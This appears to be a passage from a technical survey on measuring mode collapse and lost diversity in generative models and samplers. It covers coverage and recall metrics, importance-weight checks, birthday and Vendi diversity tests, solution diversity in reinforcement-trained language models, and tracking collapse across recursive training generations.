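Precision is perfect for a model half a unit inside the real sphere but zero for one a tenth of a unit outside it. Coverage also uses balls around real samples, so it follows the same pattern as precision. At every radius in the table, recall and coverage give opposite results for the same samples.

Larger samples reduced the asymmetry in 16 dimensions but barely changed it above 64. The paper's formal proofs are less convincing than its experiments. One proof assumes that some real sample is almost certainly at least 1.41 radii from all the others, and the other assumes that almost certainly no two real samples are farther apart than that. These assumptions cannot both be almost certain for the same sphere. The comparison of distances above needs neither.

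Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed found the same effect in photographs. They used a pretrained network to extract features from real faces and CIFAR-10 images, then moved the features toward or away from their mean. Moving them inward raised precision and lowered recall. Changing the contrast of the images had a similar effect, and washed-out pictures at 40% contrast had higher precision than unaltered ones. A model that collapses by shrinking also moves its samples inward, so in high-dimensional features it can gain precision and keep its coverage. This fits Chen's result that coverage rarely detected a 5% shrinkage of CIFAR-10 features.

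Their remedy combines scores based on real balls with scores based on generated balls, because the two kinds err in opposite directions. *Symmetric recall* is the smaller of recall and coverage. *Symmetric precision* is the smaller of precision and the share of generated balls that contain a real sample. Both symmetric scores are low whether the generated sphere is too small or too large.

### The 2025 sanity checks

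Each of these repairs addresses one fault, and its designers usually tested it on that fault. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in the position paper *All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, gathered the known failure cases, added a few of their own, and ran six pairs of scores through all of them:

- improved precision and recall;
- density and coverage;
- symmetric precision and recall;
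- Park and Kim's *probabilistic precision and recall*, which give all balls the same radius and let membership fall steadily from 1 at the centre to 0 at the edge;
- *precision cover and recall cover*, which count a ball as covered only if it contains several samples;
- *integrated α-precision and β-recall*, which first train a network to pack the real data into a sphere. For α-precision, the smallest ball that holds a given percentage of the real samples should hold the same percentage of the generated ones.

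The data are artificial, so the right answer is known. Most checks use 1,000 samples per side, average ten repetitions, and apply their pass rules automatically. A score passes on shape if it rises, falls or stays level where it should. A stricter rule, which the researchers call bounds, requires values within 0.05 of the ideal at chosen points.

The mode-dropping checks use real data with ten Gaussian clusters in 1, 8 or 64 dimensions. In the sequential version, the model loses up to nine whole clusters, one at a time. In the simultaneous version, the weights of nine clusters shrink together to zero. The table shows how the six coverage scores did on shape in these and five other checks.

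| | Recall | Coverage | Symmetric recall | Probabilistic recall | Recall cover | β-recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential dropping | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Simultaneous dropping | fail | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| One cluster, wrong width | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| Spheres of different radius | fail | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail |
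| One wide cluster over two real ones | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| One differing dimension | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Growing sample size | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |

Coverage was the only score to pass both mode-dropping checks on both shape and bounds. Fidelity scores should stay level as modes disappear, because the remaining samples are still realistic. Precision and probabilistic precision stayed level in both checks, but density did so only in the sequential one.

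Räisä and colleagues call the wide-cluster check "mode collapse", but in the terms used here it tests a different fault. The model puts one broad Gaussian over two separate real clusters, so it covers both and also fills the gap between them. No mode is missing or too narrow, and the obvious error is in fidelity. All six fidelity scores passed that check on shape. The coverage scores' failures on it are therefore weak evidence about how well they detect dropping or shrinkage.

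The failure on one differing dimension is more serious. Real and generated samples come from the same standard Gaussian, except that the generated ones are shifted by 6 standard deviations in a single coordinate, so the two sets hardly overlap. With 1,000 other coordinates, two real samples are typically about √2,002 = 44.7 apart, and a real and a generated sample are about √2,038 = 45.1 apart. Chance variation easily hides this 1% difference. For the same reason, a generator could drop a mode that differs from its neighbours in only one of many equally variable features without clearly changing coverage. The α and β scores came closest to passing and met the stricter bounds rule. The researchers suggest that their trained network learned to represent the differing coordinate.

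The sample-size check uses two overlapping unit cubes that share 20% of their volume, which should give a score of 0.2. The researchers increased both samples from 100 to 10,000 points and required the scores to settle by 1,000. None did, and many were still changing near 10,000. High dimension again explains much of this. In 64 dimensions, two cubes share 20% of their volume if one is shifted by only 2.5% of its side along each axis, a total distance of 0.2. Two random points in the cube are about 3.3 apart, so the shift barely affects nearest-neighbour distances.

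Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current score supports an absolute judgement, such as "this model covers 80% of the data". They consider three objections:

1. *Artificial data are unrealistic.* They reply that simple cases isolate one fault at a time, and that a score which fails simple cases is unlikely to work on harder ones.
2. *Some checks may be irrelevant or wrong.* They accept this, but argue that every score fails so many checks that removing a few would not rescue any of them.
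3. *A score can be useful without being perfect.* They agree, and say that users still need to know which faults a score misses.

The answer to the first objection is only partly convincing. Real image features don't vary equally and independently in 1,000 directions, so the one-dimension check is harsher than most practical cases. But the sphere problem also appeared in real photographs.

In *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) reran the checks with the original code and found that seven results changed between runs because the program drew different random numbers each time. One of their own scores failed a check with 0.947, just below the required 0.95. Individual passes and fails near a threshold therefore mean little, but failures shared by all the scores are harder to attribute to randomness or a strict cutoff.

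### Limiting what each sample can contribute

Salvy and colleagues designed their own scores to be robust to outliers and to have readable values. Let nᵢ be the number of generated samples in the ball of real sample i. Ordinary coverage asks only whether nᵢ is above zero. *Clipped Coverage* starts from

(1/N) × Σ min(nᵢ/k, 1),

so a ball needs k generated samples, as many as it has real neighbours, to count fully. In the last six-point example, each ball contains one generated sample, so the score is 0.33 instead of 1.

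A perfect model would score below 1 because some balls receive fewer than k samples by chance. To correct for this, the researchers calculate the average score of a set of M samples in which m are drawn from the target distribution and the rest lie outside every real ball. They find the m whose average matches the observed score and report m/M. A Clipped Coverage of 0.7 means that the model covers the data as well as a set with 70% real samples and 30% outside every real ball.

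*Clipped Density* limits each generated sample's contribution to 1, so crowded samples can't make up for bad ones. It also limits the radius of each real ball to the median radius, then divides the result by the score that real data gets. Without the radius limit, images from ResFlow, a model trained on CIFAR-10, had a density of 2.47, although real data would score about 1. Much of that density came from a few unusual real photographs, such as a nearly uniform grey ship. Four of them had balls that each contained more than 10,000 of the 50,000 generated images. With the radii limited, ResFlow's density fell to 0.00.

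In tests on CIFAR-10 features, Clipped Coverage was the only coverage score that fell linearly as noise images replaced real ones. In the rerun of the sanity checks, it passed both dropping checks on shape and bounds but failed the checks on differing spheres, a single differing dimension, sample size and the width of one cluster.

The best CIFAR-10 models score about 0.4 on both measures, which Salvy and colleagues describe as equivalent to 40% good samples and 60% bad ones. A model whose images all fall slightly short could get the same score, so 60% of the images aren't necessarily bad. A model can also lose variety while its fidelity is high. Guidance raised the Clipped Density of DiT-XL/2 from 0.74 to a perfect 1.00, but Stein and colleagues found that strong guidance makes that model's images of each class more repetitive.

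### One partner per sample

The capacity matching in *CADMA*, the method described earlier that pairs real and generated samples one to one, removes the double counting directly. The steps are:

1. Draw the real balls with k = 70, and reduce any radius above the average to the average.
2. Link each real sample to every generated sample inside its ball.
3. Find the largest possible set of pairs in which no sample appears twice. A standard algorithm does this exactly and adds only about 1% to the running time.

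Let n be the number of pairs, R the number of real samples with at least one link, and G the number of generated samples with at least one link. With N samples on each side, the method reports three scores:

- capacity-aware coverage = n/N
- dropping score = (R − n)/N
- collapse score = (G − n)/N

For the samples 4, 20, 21, 22, 23 and 24, all six real samples have a link but only one pair is possible, so capacity-aware coverage is 0.17. The dropping score is 0.83 and the collapse score is 0. On the ring, model C's ordinary coverage is 0.84, but its capacity-aware coverage is 0.475, which equals 1 minus its missing mass.

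The paper simulated collapse by moving samples from six of seven Gaussian clusters into the seventh, and from nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes into the tenth. As more samples move, the correct score falls in a straight line to 1/7 for the clusters and 1/10 for CIFAR-10. Two other tests replaced good samples with outliers. The table gives the average distance between each score and the correct line.

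| | Gaussian collapse | CIFAR-10 collapse | Average of all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.206 | 0.252 | 0.213 |
| Coverage | 0.204 | 0.239 | 0.209 |
| Clipped Coverage | 0.025 | 0.051 | 0.035 |
| Capacity-aware coverage | 0.019 | 0.039 | 0.027 |

The new method improves greatly on recall and ordinary coverage but only slightly on Clipped Coverage, which had a slightly lower error in the Gaussian outlier test (0.020 against 0.023). The tests also suit the new method, since the correct line is 1 minus the missing mass, which matching estimates almost directly. The errors apply only to the coverage score. The dropping and collapse scores have no correct line, so the paper checks whether they rise and fall as expected. In the Gaussian test, the dropping score rose while the six clusters were losing samples, but fell at the end, when those clusters were empty and had no links left.

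Raising the guidance strength of DiT-XL/2 from 1.5 to 4 on ImageNet improved capacity-aware coverage from 0.786 to 0.826 and the dropping score from 0.087 to 0.035. Only the collapse score got worse, rising from 0.042 to 0.145, which showed that the samples were crowding together. These figures used k = 20, and the paper found on CIFAR-10 that small values of k lower coverage even when the two sets match. Its ImageNet table doesn't include a second set of real images for comparison, so it isn't clear how far 0.826 is from perfect.

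All the planted collapses in the paper move samples between modes, and none narrows a mode. Capacity-aware coverage would probably miss narrowing. In the six-point example, the model that always produces 4 gets a perfect result, because each of its six copies lies in every ball and can be paired with a different real sample. On the ring with 1,000 samples per side, a ball that holds 70 of a cluster's 125 real points is so wide that nearly all of model B's samples could be paired with real ones. In high dimensions, a generated sphere with half the real radius lies inside nearly every real ball, so capacity-aware coverage would be close to 1 and both fault scores close to 0.

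Ordinary recall drops to zero in that last case, and it detected Chen's planted 5% shrinkage far more often than coverage did. An evaluator who uses capacity matching can therefore also report recall, and test both on real features moved 5% or 10% toward the centre of their class. The paper leaves text, audio and graphs for future work, and an evaluator working with those would need to check the choice of k separately on matched sets of real data.

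## Checking for collapse without a reference sample

Coverage scores are computed from balls drawn around real samples, which are unavailable in two common situations. A physicist may know the formula for a distribution but have no draws from it. When a user asks a language model for a joke or a metaphor, there is usually neither a formula nor a collection of answers to use as the target.

### Importance weights and effective sample size

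In statistical physics, the probability of an arrangement x of atoms depends on its energy E(x):

p(x) = f(x)/Z, where f(x) = exp(−E(x)).

Z, the *normalising constant*, is the total of f over all arrangements. A computer can evaluate f at any one point, but Z is usually unknown and drawing from P is hard. Neural samplers learn to draw from P using f alone.

The standard health check needs a sampler that can compute its own density q(x). Each draw then gets an *importance weight* w(x) = f(x)/q(x), which is large where the sampler visits too rarely. The *effective sample size* (ESS), as a share of the n draws, is

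ESS = (Σw)² / (n × Σw²).

The effective sample size (ESS), expressed as a fraction of the number of draws, is 1 if all the weights are equal and close to 0 if a few draws have most of the weight. An ESS of 0.45 means that 1,000 draws are worth roughly 450 draws from the target distribution.

This check has a serious blind spot. Suppose the sampler reproduces one part of the target exactly and never leaves it, and that this part holds a share ω of the target. Inside it, q(x) = p(x)/ω, because the sampler packs all its probability into a region that should hold only ω. Every draw therefore has the weight

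w = Z × p(x) / (p(x)/ω) = Zω.

This doesn't depend on x, so all n weights are equal and

ESS = (nZω)² / (n × n(Zω)²) = 1.

The score is perfect however small ω is, while the missing mass is 1 − ω.

Xu tested this on a target with eight Gaussian clusters in 16 dimensions. A sampler that reproduced only one cluster, of weight 0.129, had an ESS of about 0.99 while missing 87% of the target. Some networks trained by minimising reverse KL, which penalises lost modes only weakly, also had a high ESS, between 0.91 and 0.97. They reached two of the eight clusters and missed 78% to 87% of the target.

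### What normalising constants reveal

The weights also give an estimate of Z. Their average over the sampler's draws is, in expectation, the total of f over the region the sampler reaches, which equals Z × (1 − lost support). Lost support is the share of the target's probability in modes that the sampler never enters. If a separate method estimates Z, the lost support is approximately the fraction by which the average weight falls below that estimate.

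The shortfall does not include misallocated weight, the other part of the missing mass. On the ring, model C's draws from its oversampled cluster have weight 0.192Z and the rest 2.5Z. The average is 0.65 × 0.192Z + 0.35 × 2.5Z = Z, the same as for a perfect model. More computation would not help, because the expected average is Z whatever the proportions.

| | ESS | Shortfall in Z | Missing mass |
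|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (drops two clusters) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Model B (halves the width) | falls toward 0 as n grows | 0 | 0 |
| Model C (overweights one cluster) | 0.45 | 0 | 0.525 |

Model B's ESS falls because its rare draws far from a cluster's centre have very large weights. ESS therefore detects B and C but not A, and the shortfall detects only A.

Xu confirmed the pattern on samplers with deliberately wrong mode weights. For those that reached every mode, the comparison of normalising constants returned 0.0000, even when they misallocated as much as 64% of the target. ESS did fall, to 0.14 for the worst sampler.

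### A three-step check

Xu's own method estimates the missing mass directly, and needs only f, its derivatives and some draws from the sampler:

1. *Search for modes.* Start an optimiser from many random points and let each run climb to a peak of f. The last stage uses second derivatives, because runs that used only slopes often stopped at saddle points on stretched targets.
2. *Estimate each mode's mass.* Fit a Gaussian to the peak. In d dimensions its mass is f(peak) × (2π)^(d/2) / √det A, where A is the matrix of second derivatives of −ln f at the peak. Divide by the total over all peaks to get each mode's share, p(j).
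3. *Count samples.* Assign each of the sampler's draws to the nearest mode, allowing for the mode's shape, to get q(j). The two sets of shares then give the missing mass.

In two dimensions, for example, a peak four times as tall and half as wide as another has the same mass. Real modes are not exactly Gaussian, but an error that inflates every mode by the same factor cancels in the division.

The table compares the error in the estimated missing mass with the error of a well-tuned reference method, annealed sequential Monte Carlo, which estimates Z by gradually moving a population of points from a simple distribution to the target. The table gives compute as a share of the compute used to train the sampler.

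| Target, in 16 dimensions | Error of the check at 2.7% | Error of the reference | Cost of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture, 8 modes | 0.018 | 0.015 | 71% |
| Many-Well, 32 modes | 0.0014 | 0.0080 | 282% |
| Many-Well, rotated and stretched | 0.0008 | 0.111 | 282% |

On the Gaussian mixture, the check was slightly less accurate than the reference until Xu used a more extensive search. Its error fell to 0.0001 when the search used 10.4% as much compute as training.

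The method also works on samplers that cannot compute q(x), for which ESS and the shortfall cannot be calculated. The first section's two samplers with opposite faults are examples. One reached 1 of the 32 Many-Well modes and missed 0.569 of the target. The other, trained with a different limit on gradients, reached all 32 but misallocated 0.559. The method estimated both values to within 0.006. However, it compares only the weights of modes, so it would pass a sampler like model B. Where q(x) is available, ESS can detect the faults it misses.

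### Where the check fails

The estimate depends on the search finding every important mode. If one random start reaches a mode with probability α, all R starts miss it with probability (1 − α)ᴿ. For α = 0.001, this probability is 77% with 256 starts and 36% with 1,024. A missed mode can make the estimate too high or too low. If two modes have weight 0.5 each, and both the sampler and the search find only the same one, the estimate is 0 when the true value is 0.5.

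Xu compares the full search with one that uses a quarter of the starts, and distrusts the estimate if the number of modes or their total mass grows by 10% or more from the smaller search to the full one. A third rule limits the mass in modes that only one start reached. Of 60 runs, 16 passed these rules, and 15 of those had errors below 0.01. Xu chose the thresholds by judgement, and they may not carry over to other targets.

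A cluster of 13 atoms that attract and repel one another was a harder case. Its energy has about 1,500 local minima. Moving or rotating the whole cluster doesn't change the energy, so the curvature is zero in six directions and the mass formula breaks down, although chemical physics has a standard fix. At higher temperatures, where many minima share the probability, a search with 500 starts captured only 3% to 4% of the weight. At low temperatures it captured all of it, but a single minimum then holds nearly all the weight, so there are no other significant modes for a model to drop. Xu therefore doesn't demonstrate the check on this system. The check also takes longer as the dimension grows, and Xu extrapolates that it would take as long as training at about 700 dimensions.

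No method of this kind can certify that nothing is missing. Suppose an algorithm evaluates f and its derivatives at N points and reports a missing mass. Now suppose a second target equals f plus a Gaussian bump of standard deviation 1, far from all N points, with 99 times the total mass of f. The bump holds 99% of the second target's mass, but at the N points it changes f by less than the computer's rounding error. The algorithm therefore receives the same numbers and gives the same answer for both targets, and that answer must be badly wrong for one of them.

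There is always somewhere to put the bump that is far enough from every queried point. For a 16-dimensional target with Z = 1 and a precision of 10⁻¹⁶, the bump has to be about 10 units away from each one, and ten thousand balls of that radius cannot cover a ball of radius 19.

### The birthday test

There is no formula f for images, but a generator with too little variety will eventually repeat itself. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used this as a test. They drew a batch of s images, used a program to pick the 20 most similar pairs, checked those pairs by eye for near-duplicates, and repeated the process with new batches.

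The arithmetic is that of shared birthdays. If a generator produces N images with equal probability, a batch contains about s²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/N. The chance of at least one match is about

1 − exp(−s²/(2N)).

Setting this to one half gives N = s²/(2 ln 2), or 0.72 × s².

Two GANs trained on celebrity portraits produced a near-duplicate in about half of all batches of 400 faces. By the exact formula, that implies roughly 115,000 distinct images. Arora and Zhang use a simpler rule of thumb, the square of the batch size, which gives 160,000. Batches of 640 contained a duplicate 90% of the time, which implies about 89,000 by the exact formula, fairly close to the estimate from batches of 400. All these estimates are below the 200,000 or more photographs in the training set. The training images nearest to the duplicates were clearly different pictures, so copying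 does not explain the duplicates.

For a third GAN, batches had to reach 1,000 images before half of them contained a duplicate. The batch size needed also varied by class. For a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, batches of 50 were enough for cars and frogs, while aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships needed 500.

The formula assumes that all N images are equally likely. In general, two draws match with probability Σq², the sum of the squared probabilities of the images, so the test estimates 1/Σq². A generator that returned one picture 10% of the time and never repeated any other would produce a duplicate in about 61% of batches of 20, even though it can produce a huge number of different images. Arora and Zhang accept this because repeating one picture so often is itself a fault.

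### The Vendi score

The *Vendi score*, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, replaces the yes-or-no judgement of a duplicate with degrees of similarity. The evaluator chooses a function that gives each pair of samples a similarity between 0 and 1, and puts the values for n samples in an n × n matrix K. The eigenvalues of K/n, written λ, are never negative and add up to 1, so they behave like the shares of different kinds of sample. The score is

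exp(−Σ λ ln λ).

The score is 1 if all n samples are identical and n if no two are at all alike. For two samples with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. With s = 0.5 the score is 1.75, and with s = 0.9 it is 1.22.

If samples in the same group have similarity 1 and samples in different groups have similarity 0, the eigenvalues are simply the groups' shares. The ring's target then scores 8. Model C scores

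exp(−0.65 ln 0.65 − 7 × 0.05 ln 0.05) = 3.8,

so its eight unequal clusters are as diverse as 3.8 equal ones.

With a finer similarity, variation inside the groups counts too. The right-hand column uses a Gaussian kernel with σ = 0.1 as the similarity and assumes large samples.

| | Same cluster 1, different clusters 0 | Gaussian similarity of width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 8 | 69 |
| Model A | 6 | 52 |
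| Model B | 8 | 24 |
| Model C | 3.8 | 32 |

The score detects model B only with the finer similarity, and no single value identifies the fault.

Average dissimilarity is simpler than the Vendi score but becomes less sensitive as variety grows. For equally sized, unrelated groups, it rises only from 0.875 with 8 groups to 0.938 with 16, while the Vendi score doubles. Friedman and Dieng found that one molecule generator ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but last by Vendi score, because its output contained clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules.

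In *The Vendi Score*, two GANs that had produced all 1,000 combinations of stacked digits scored 747 and 867, against 944 for real data. Unequal class proportions explain only part of this, because the effective number of classes was 921 and 949, against 951 for real data. The remaining gap is harder to interpret than the paper suggests. The similarity function uses only a classifier's probabilities, so if the classifier were certain of every image, the Vendi score would equal the effective number of classes. The gap must come from images the classifier was unsure of, which could simply be badly drawn digits.

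*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the score by adding an adjustable *order*. Low orders give rare kinds more influence, while the score at infinite order depends mainly on the most common kind. Model C scores 8 at order 0, 3.8 at order 1 (the ordinary score) and 1/0.65 = 1.5 at infinite order. The paper recommends an order between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates.

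### Both tests depend on the similarity measure

Both numbers depend on the choice of similarity function as well as on the model. If the Gaussian similarity on the ring had a width of 100, all four distributions would score about 1, and with a width of 0.0001, 1,000 samples from any of them would score nearly 1,000.

In *GAIT*, Gallego, Vani and colleagues (2020) computed a closely related effective number at different widths for 1,000 points from six Gaussian clusters. The number fell as the width grew, but levelled off near six before falling further. A form of the birthday test gave a similar curve when they varied the distance that counted as a match. It is therefore safer to compute the score over a range of widths and look for such a plateau than to pick one width.

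For the birthday test, Arora and Zhang compared faces, which were all centred and aligned, by their pixels, and CIFAR-10 images by a classifier's features. A cruder similarity measure misses some duplicates and makes the generator look more varied, so their estimates are upper bounds. The test failed on blurry images because a person could not tell whether two of them showed the same thing. The most similar pairs of generated bedrooms shared only a noise pattern. This pattern, itself a fault, appeared in 43 of 900 images.

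Random noise gets a high Vendi score, as Friedman and Dieng warn, so a diversity score is only meaningful beside a measure of quality.

### Counting different solutions to one problem

Some tasks don't require choosing a similarity measure, because a program can determine both whether an answer is correct and which solution it uses. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, October 2026) uses such tasks. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards every correct one equally. The paper's benchmark, ModeBench, has five kinds of problem with several solutions each: colouring a graph, reaching a target number by arithmetic, writing a small Python function, choosing algebra steps, and planning a recipe within constraints.

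Their measure is the chance that two correct answers use different solutions. If solution c accounts for a share q(c) of the correct answers, this *pairwise correct-mode diversity* (PCMD) is

1 − Σ q(c)².

The sum is the matching probability from the birthday test, so one minus the sum is the probability that two correct answers differ. The fraction of pairs in a sample that differ estimates this probability. If six of eight correct answers use one solution and two use another, 12 of the 28 pairs differ, so the estimate is 0.43.

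Two more familiar measures are the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts and the number of distinct correct solutions among them. Both rise with accuracy, so they can improve while a model collapses. In this made-up example, training raises accuracy and concentrates the answers:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one attempt | 10% | 95% |
| Shares of correct answers | four solutions, 25% each | two solutions, 90% and 10% |
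| At least one correct in eight | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Expected distinct solutions in eight | 0.73 | 1.55 |
| PCMD | 0.75 | 0.18 |

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with three reinforcement-learning methods on all five kinds of problem. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On the Python problems, the model had solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards. PCMD needs at least two correct answers to a problem, so the averages before and after training can cover different problems. That makes the size of each drop less certain than its direction.

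At the optimum that GX-Chen and colleagues described, answers with equal rewards keep their original ratio. d'Aliberti and colleagues argue that training can drift away from that ratio. A slightly more common answer appears in more training samples, gets more reinforcement, and becomes more common still. Once an answer becomes rare, it hardly appears in the samples and so gets almost no reinforcement.

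To counter this, they store one example of each solution the model finds and train on the stored examples equally. On a smaller model, this nearly doubled both the chance of a correct answer in eight attempts and the effective number of solutions, compared with a standard method.

In tests of seven large hosted models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the effective number of solutions, 1/(1 − PCMD), ranged from 1.17 to 1.47. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 1,024 correct answers to 128 of the harder graph problems, and 95% of the pairs of answers to the same problem used the same colouring, compared with about 19% for an even spread over the valid colourings. Asking more often helped little. On the hardest Python problems tested, 512 attempts per problem produced an average of 1.3 different solutions out of about 355.

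These figures show concentration in the hosted models but not its cause, because there is no version of each model from before reinforcement learning to compare with. They also depend on the wording of the prompt and on what counts as a solution. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost one more distinct solution among eight correct answers when the algebra problems were worded more neutrally. For the Python problems, counting a number's paired factors as one solution reduced the remedy's advantage from 0.43 extra solutions to 0.08 at one difficulty level and to zero at the next.

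Combining models partly compensates for collapse without requiring more answers. For all 21 pairs of hosted models, four answers from each model contained more distinct solutions than eight answers from just one of the two did on average.

### Repeated answers to open questions

A simple program cannot decide whether two jokes are the same, so benchmarks of open-ended answers need another judge. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,100 prompts, of which the team wrote 100 and took 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each model answers every prompt ten times independently. A small language model, trained on 1,000 pairs of answers that the team had labelled, then judges whether a user who had seen one answer in a pair would gain anything from the other. The score is the number of groups of equivalent answers among the ten.

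| | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

*Utility* is a score that counts an answer's quality only if the answer differs from earlier ones, and it gives later answers less weight. The smallest Llama model gave the most varied answers but had a lower utility than GPT-4o, so a lot of its variety was of little use. Within the Gemma family, larger models gave less varied answers. All of these models are now old.

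The judge's labels matched people's on 79 of 100 test pairs, which limits how low the score can go. If it wrongly separated one equivalent pair in five, ten equivalent answers would form about two groups on average. A score of 1.76 may therefore mean that the model gave practically the same answer every time.

The study has a human baseline, which is unusual. Eight of its authors answered the 100 prompts the team had written, and their answers were more varied than those of most models. Asked for the best car to buy in 2023, they named eight different cars, while five answers from GPT-4o all recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Three models matched the human diversity when they could see their earlier answers and had to give a different one. Like random numbers written in one long response, these answers show that a model can produce variety on request, but not that its independent answers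 vary.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, compared texts by the cosine similarity of their features. They asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. The average similarity between one model's answers to a question exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page.

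For scale, the study gives similarities of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated questions, though its current version says that this is not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used answers from 43 of the original models to measure the similarity between answers to the same question that express different ideas. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8, so much of the raw similarity comes from answering the same question. The original study's same-question pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains with the better baseline.

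They also re-examined the study's best-known example, a scatter plot of metaphors about time that seemed to show two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In a new set of 750 answers from 15 models, a language model labelled what each answer compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of answers and the weaver in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. The effective number of metaphors was 6.2 when every comparison was counted, and 1.9 among the 617 answers that settled on one metaphor. The answers were highly concentrated on one dominant metaphor, but many rare ones also appeared, which is misweighting more than dropping. The two-dimensional plots captured only 25% to 41% of the variance.

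Changing the prompt can raise a similarity score much more than a count of ideas. When the prompt cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery, the score, which measures how many directions the answers' features occupy, more than tripled. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

### When low diversity is correct

A low diversity score indicates collapse only if the target distribution is diverse. A model that always answers "4" when asked for 2 + 2 has not collapsed. A sampler that always returns the same arrangement of the 13 atoms at low temperature has not collapsed either, because that arrangement has nearly all the probability.

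For open questions, someone has to decide what P should be. Zhang and colleagues note that one person asked repeatedly which car is best would probably give the same answer each time, while a crowd would give many different answers. A model meant to act as a consistent adviser should resemble the person, but one meant to reflect the range of reasonable opinion should resemble the crowd, because otherwise it steers all its users toward one view. In medicine or law, consistency matters more.

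d'Aliberti and colleagues note that a different correct answer may be risky or costly, and that their measure does not account for an answer's value. But they do show a practical benefit of variety. They removed an option from each problem, such as one colour in a graph, and checked whether any of the model's earlier answers still worked. With four correct answers per graph problem, the chance that at least one still worked was about 20 percentage points higher for the model trained to keep its solutions.

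The river metaphor shows why human answers would be the most useful reference. Schaeffer and colleagues observe that people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that does so 80% of the time may be reproducing human habit or exaggerating it. They crowdsourced answers to three prompts but suspected that language models had written most of them, so they did not use them as a human baseline.

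## Following collapse over training and over generations

A series of scores can show when a collapse began and how fast it is proceeding, which a single score cannot. The series may follow checkpoints, which are saved states of one model during training, or generations of recursive training, in which each new model learns partly or wholly from the previous model's output.

### Keeping the measurement fixed

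Scores in a series are comparable only if the evaluator chooses the reference sample, feature map, bins and sample size at the start and keeps them fixed. With 1,000 bins, for example, cutting the sample from 10,000 to 2,500 partway through raises a perfect model's estimated KL by about 0.15 nats. Refitting the bins to each generation's output is worse, because no bin then covers a mode that has vanished, and the histogram can't show the loss.

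Prompts and sampling settings must stay the same too. *SIGMA* (2026), a study of language models trained on their own text, uses the term "evaluation drift" for score changes that come from new prompts or settings rather than the model. Human judges' standards can also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analysed votes on answers from 18 language models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. Subtracting the monthly change on pairs that did not involve the model cut the average to 0.19 points. Evaluators who rely on human judges should therefore have them rescore a frozen set of old samples each time.

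The random seed is the one setting that should change between generations. In *Break Step* (2026), eight language models trained on their own text. With a new seed for each generation, five drifted only slowly, while the other three lost coherence within three generations. Reusing the same sampling noise in every generation added a much faster collapse into repeated phrases.

Comparing each generation only with its predecessor works less well than comparing it with a fixed reference, because small changes often go undetected. Chen's permutation test on FID rarely detected a 5% shrinkage. A model that shrank by 5% in every generation would pass nearly all such comparisons, yet after ten generations it would have only about 60% of its original spread. Distances also have no sign, so ten equal steps look the same whether they cancel or add up. Once a model has collapsed to a single output, later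 generations reproduce that output exactly, and the distance between successive generations is zero.

Comparisons between consecutive generations measure how fast a model is changing, so they can supplement comparisons with a fixed reference. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) measures how far a model's internal features move between generations. It also tracks the entropy of the model's predictions on a fixed "anchor" set and the share of rare words in its text.

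The fixed reference can be real data or the first model. Distance from real data includes the first model's fitting error, which no later step caused. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures drift from the first generation.

Testing many checkpoints also produces false alarms. If an evaluator tests 200 checkpoints at the 5% level, about ten will fail even if none has collapsed, so each alarm needs confirmation on a second, unused reference sample. Following two measures that miss different kinds of failure also helps. In the percolation study, FID kept improving while the samples seemed to be shrinking.

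### A variance that shrinks while its average stays the same

The simplest recursive model starts as a Gaussian with a known mean and a variance of 1. In each generation, we draw n samples from the current Gaussian and use their average squared distance from the mean as the variance of the next one.

Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor. The factor averages exactly 1, and for n = 100 its standard deviation is 0.14. Because the factors are independent, the average variance over many runs stays at 1 forever. A typical run behaves differently, because gains and losses of equal size don't cancel when they multiply. For example, a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 0.99. The logarithm of the factor averages about −1/n, so after T rounds the typical variance is about

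e^(−T/n).

The table gives values for n = 100, treating the logarithm of the variance as Gaussian.

| Rounds | Average variance | Typical (median) variance | Runs above their starting variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 41% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.37 | 24% |
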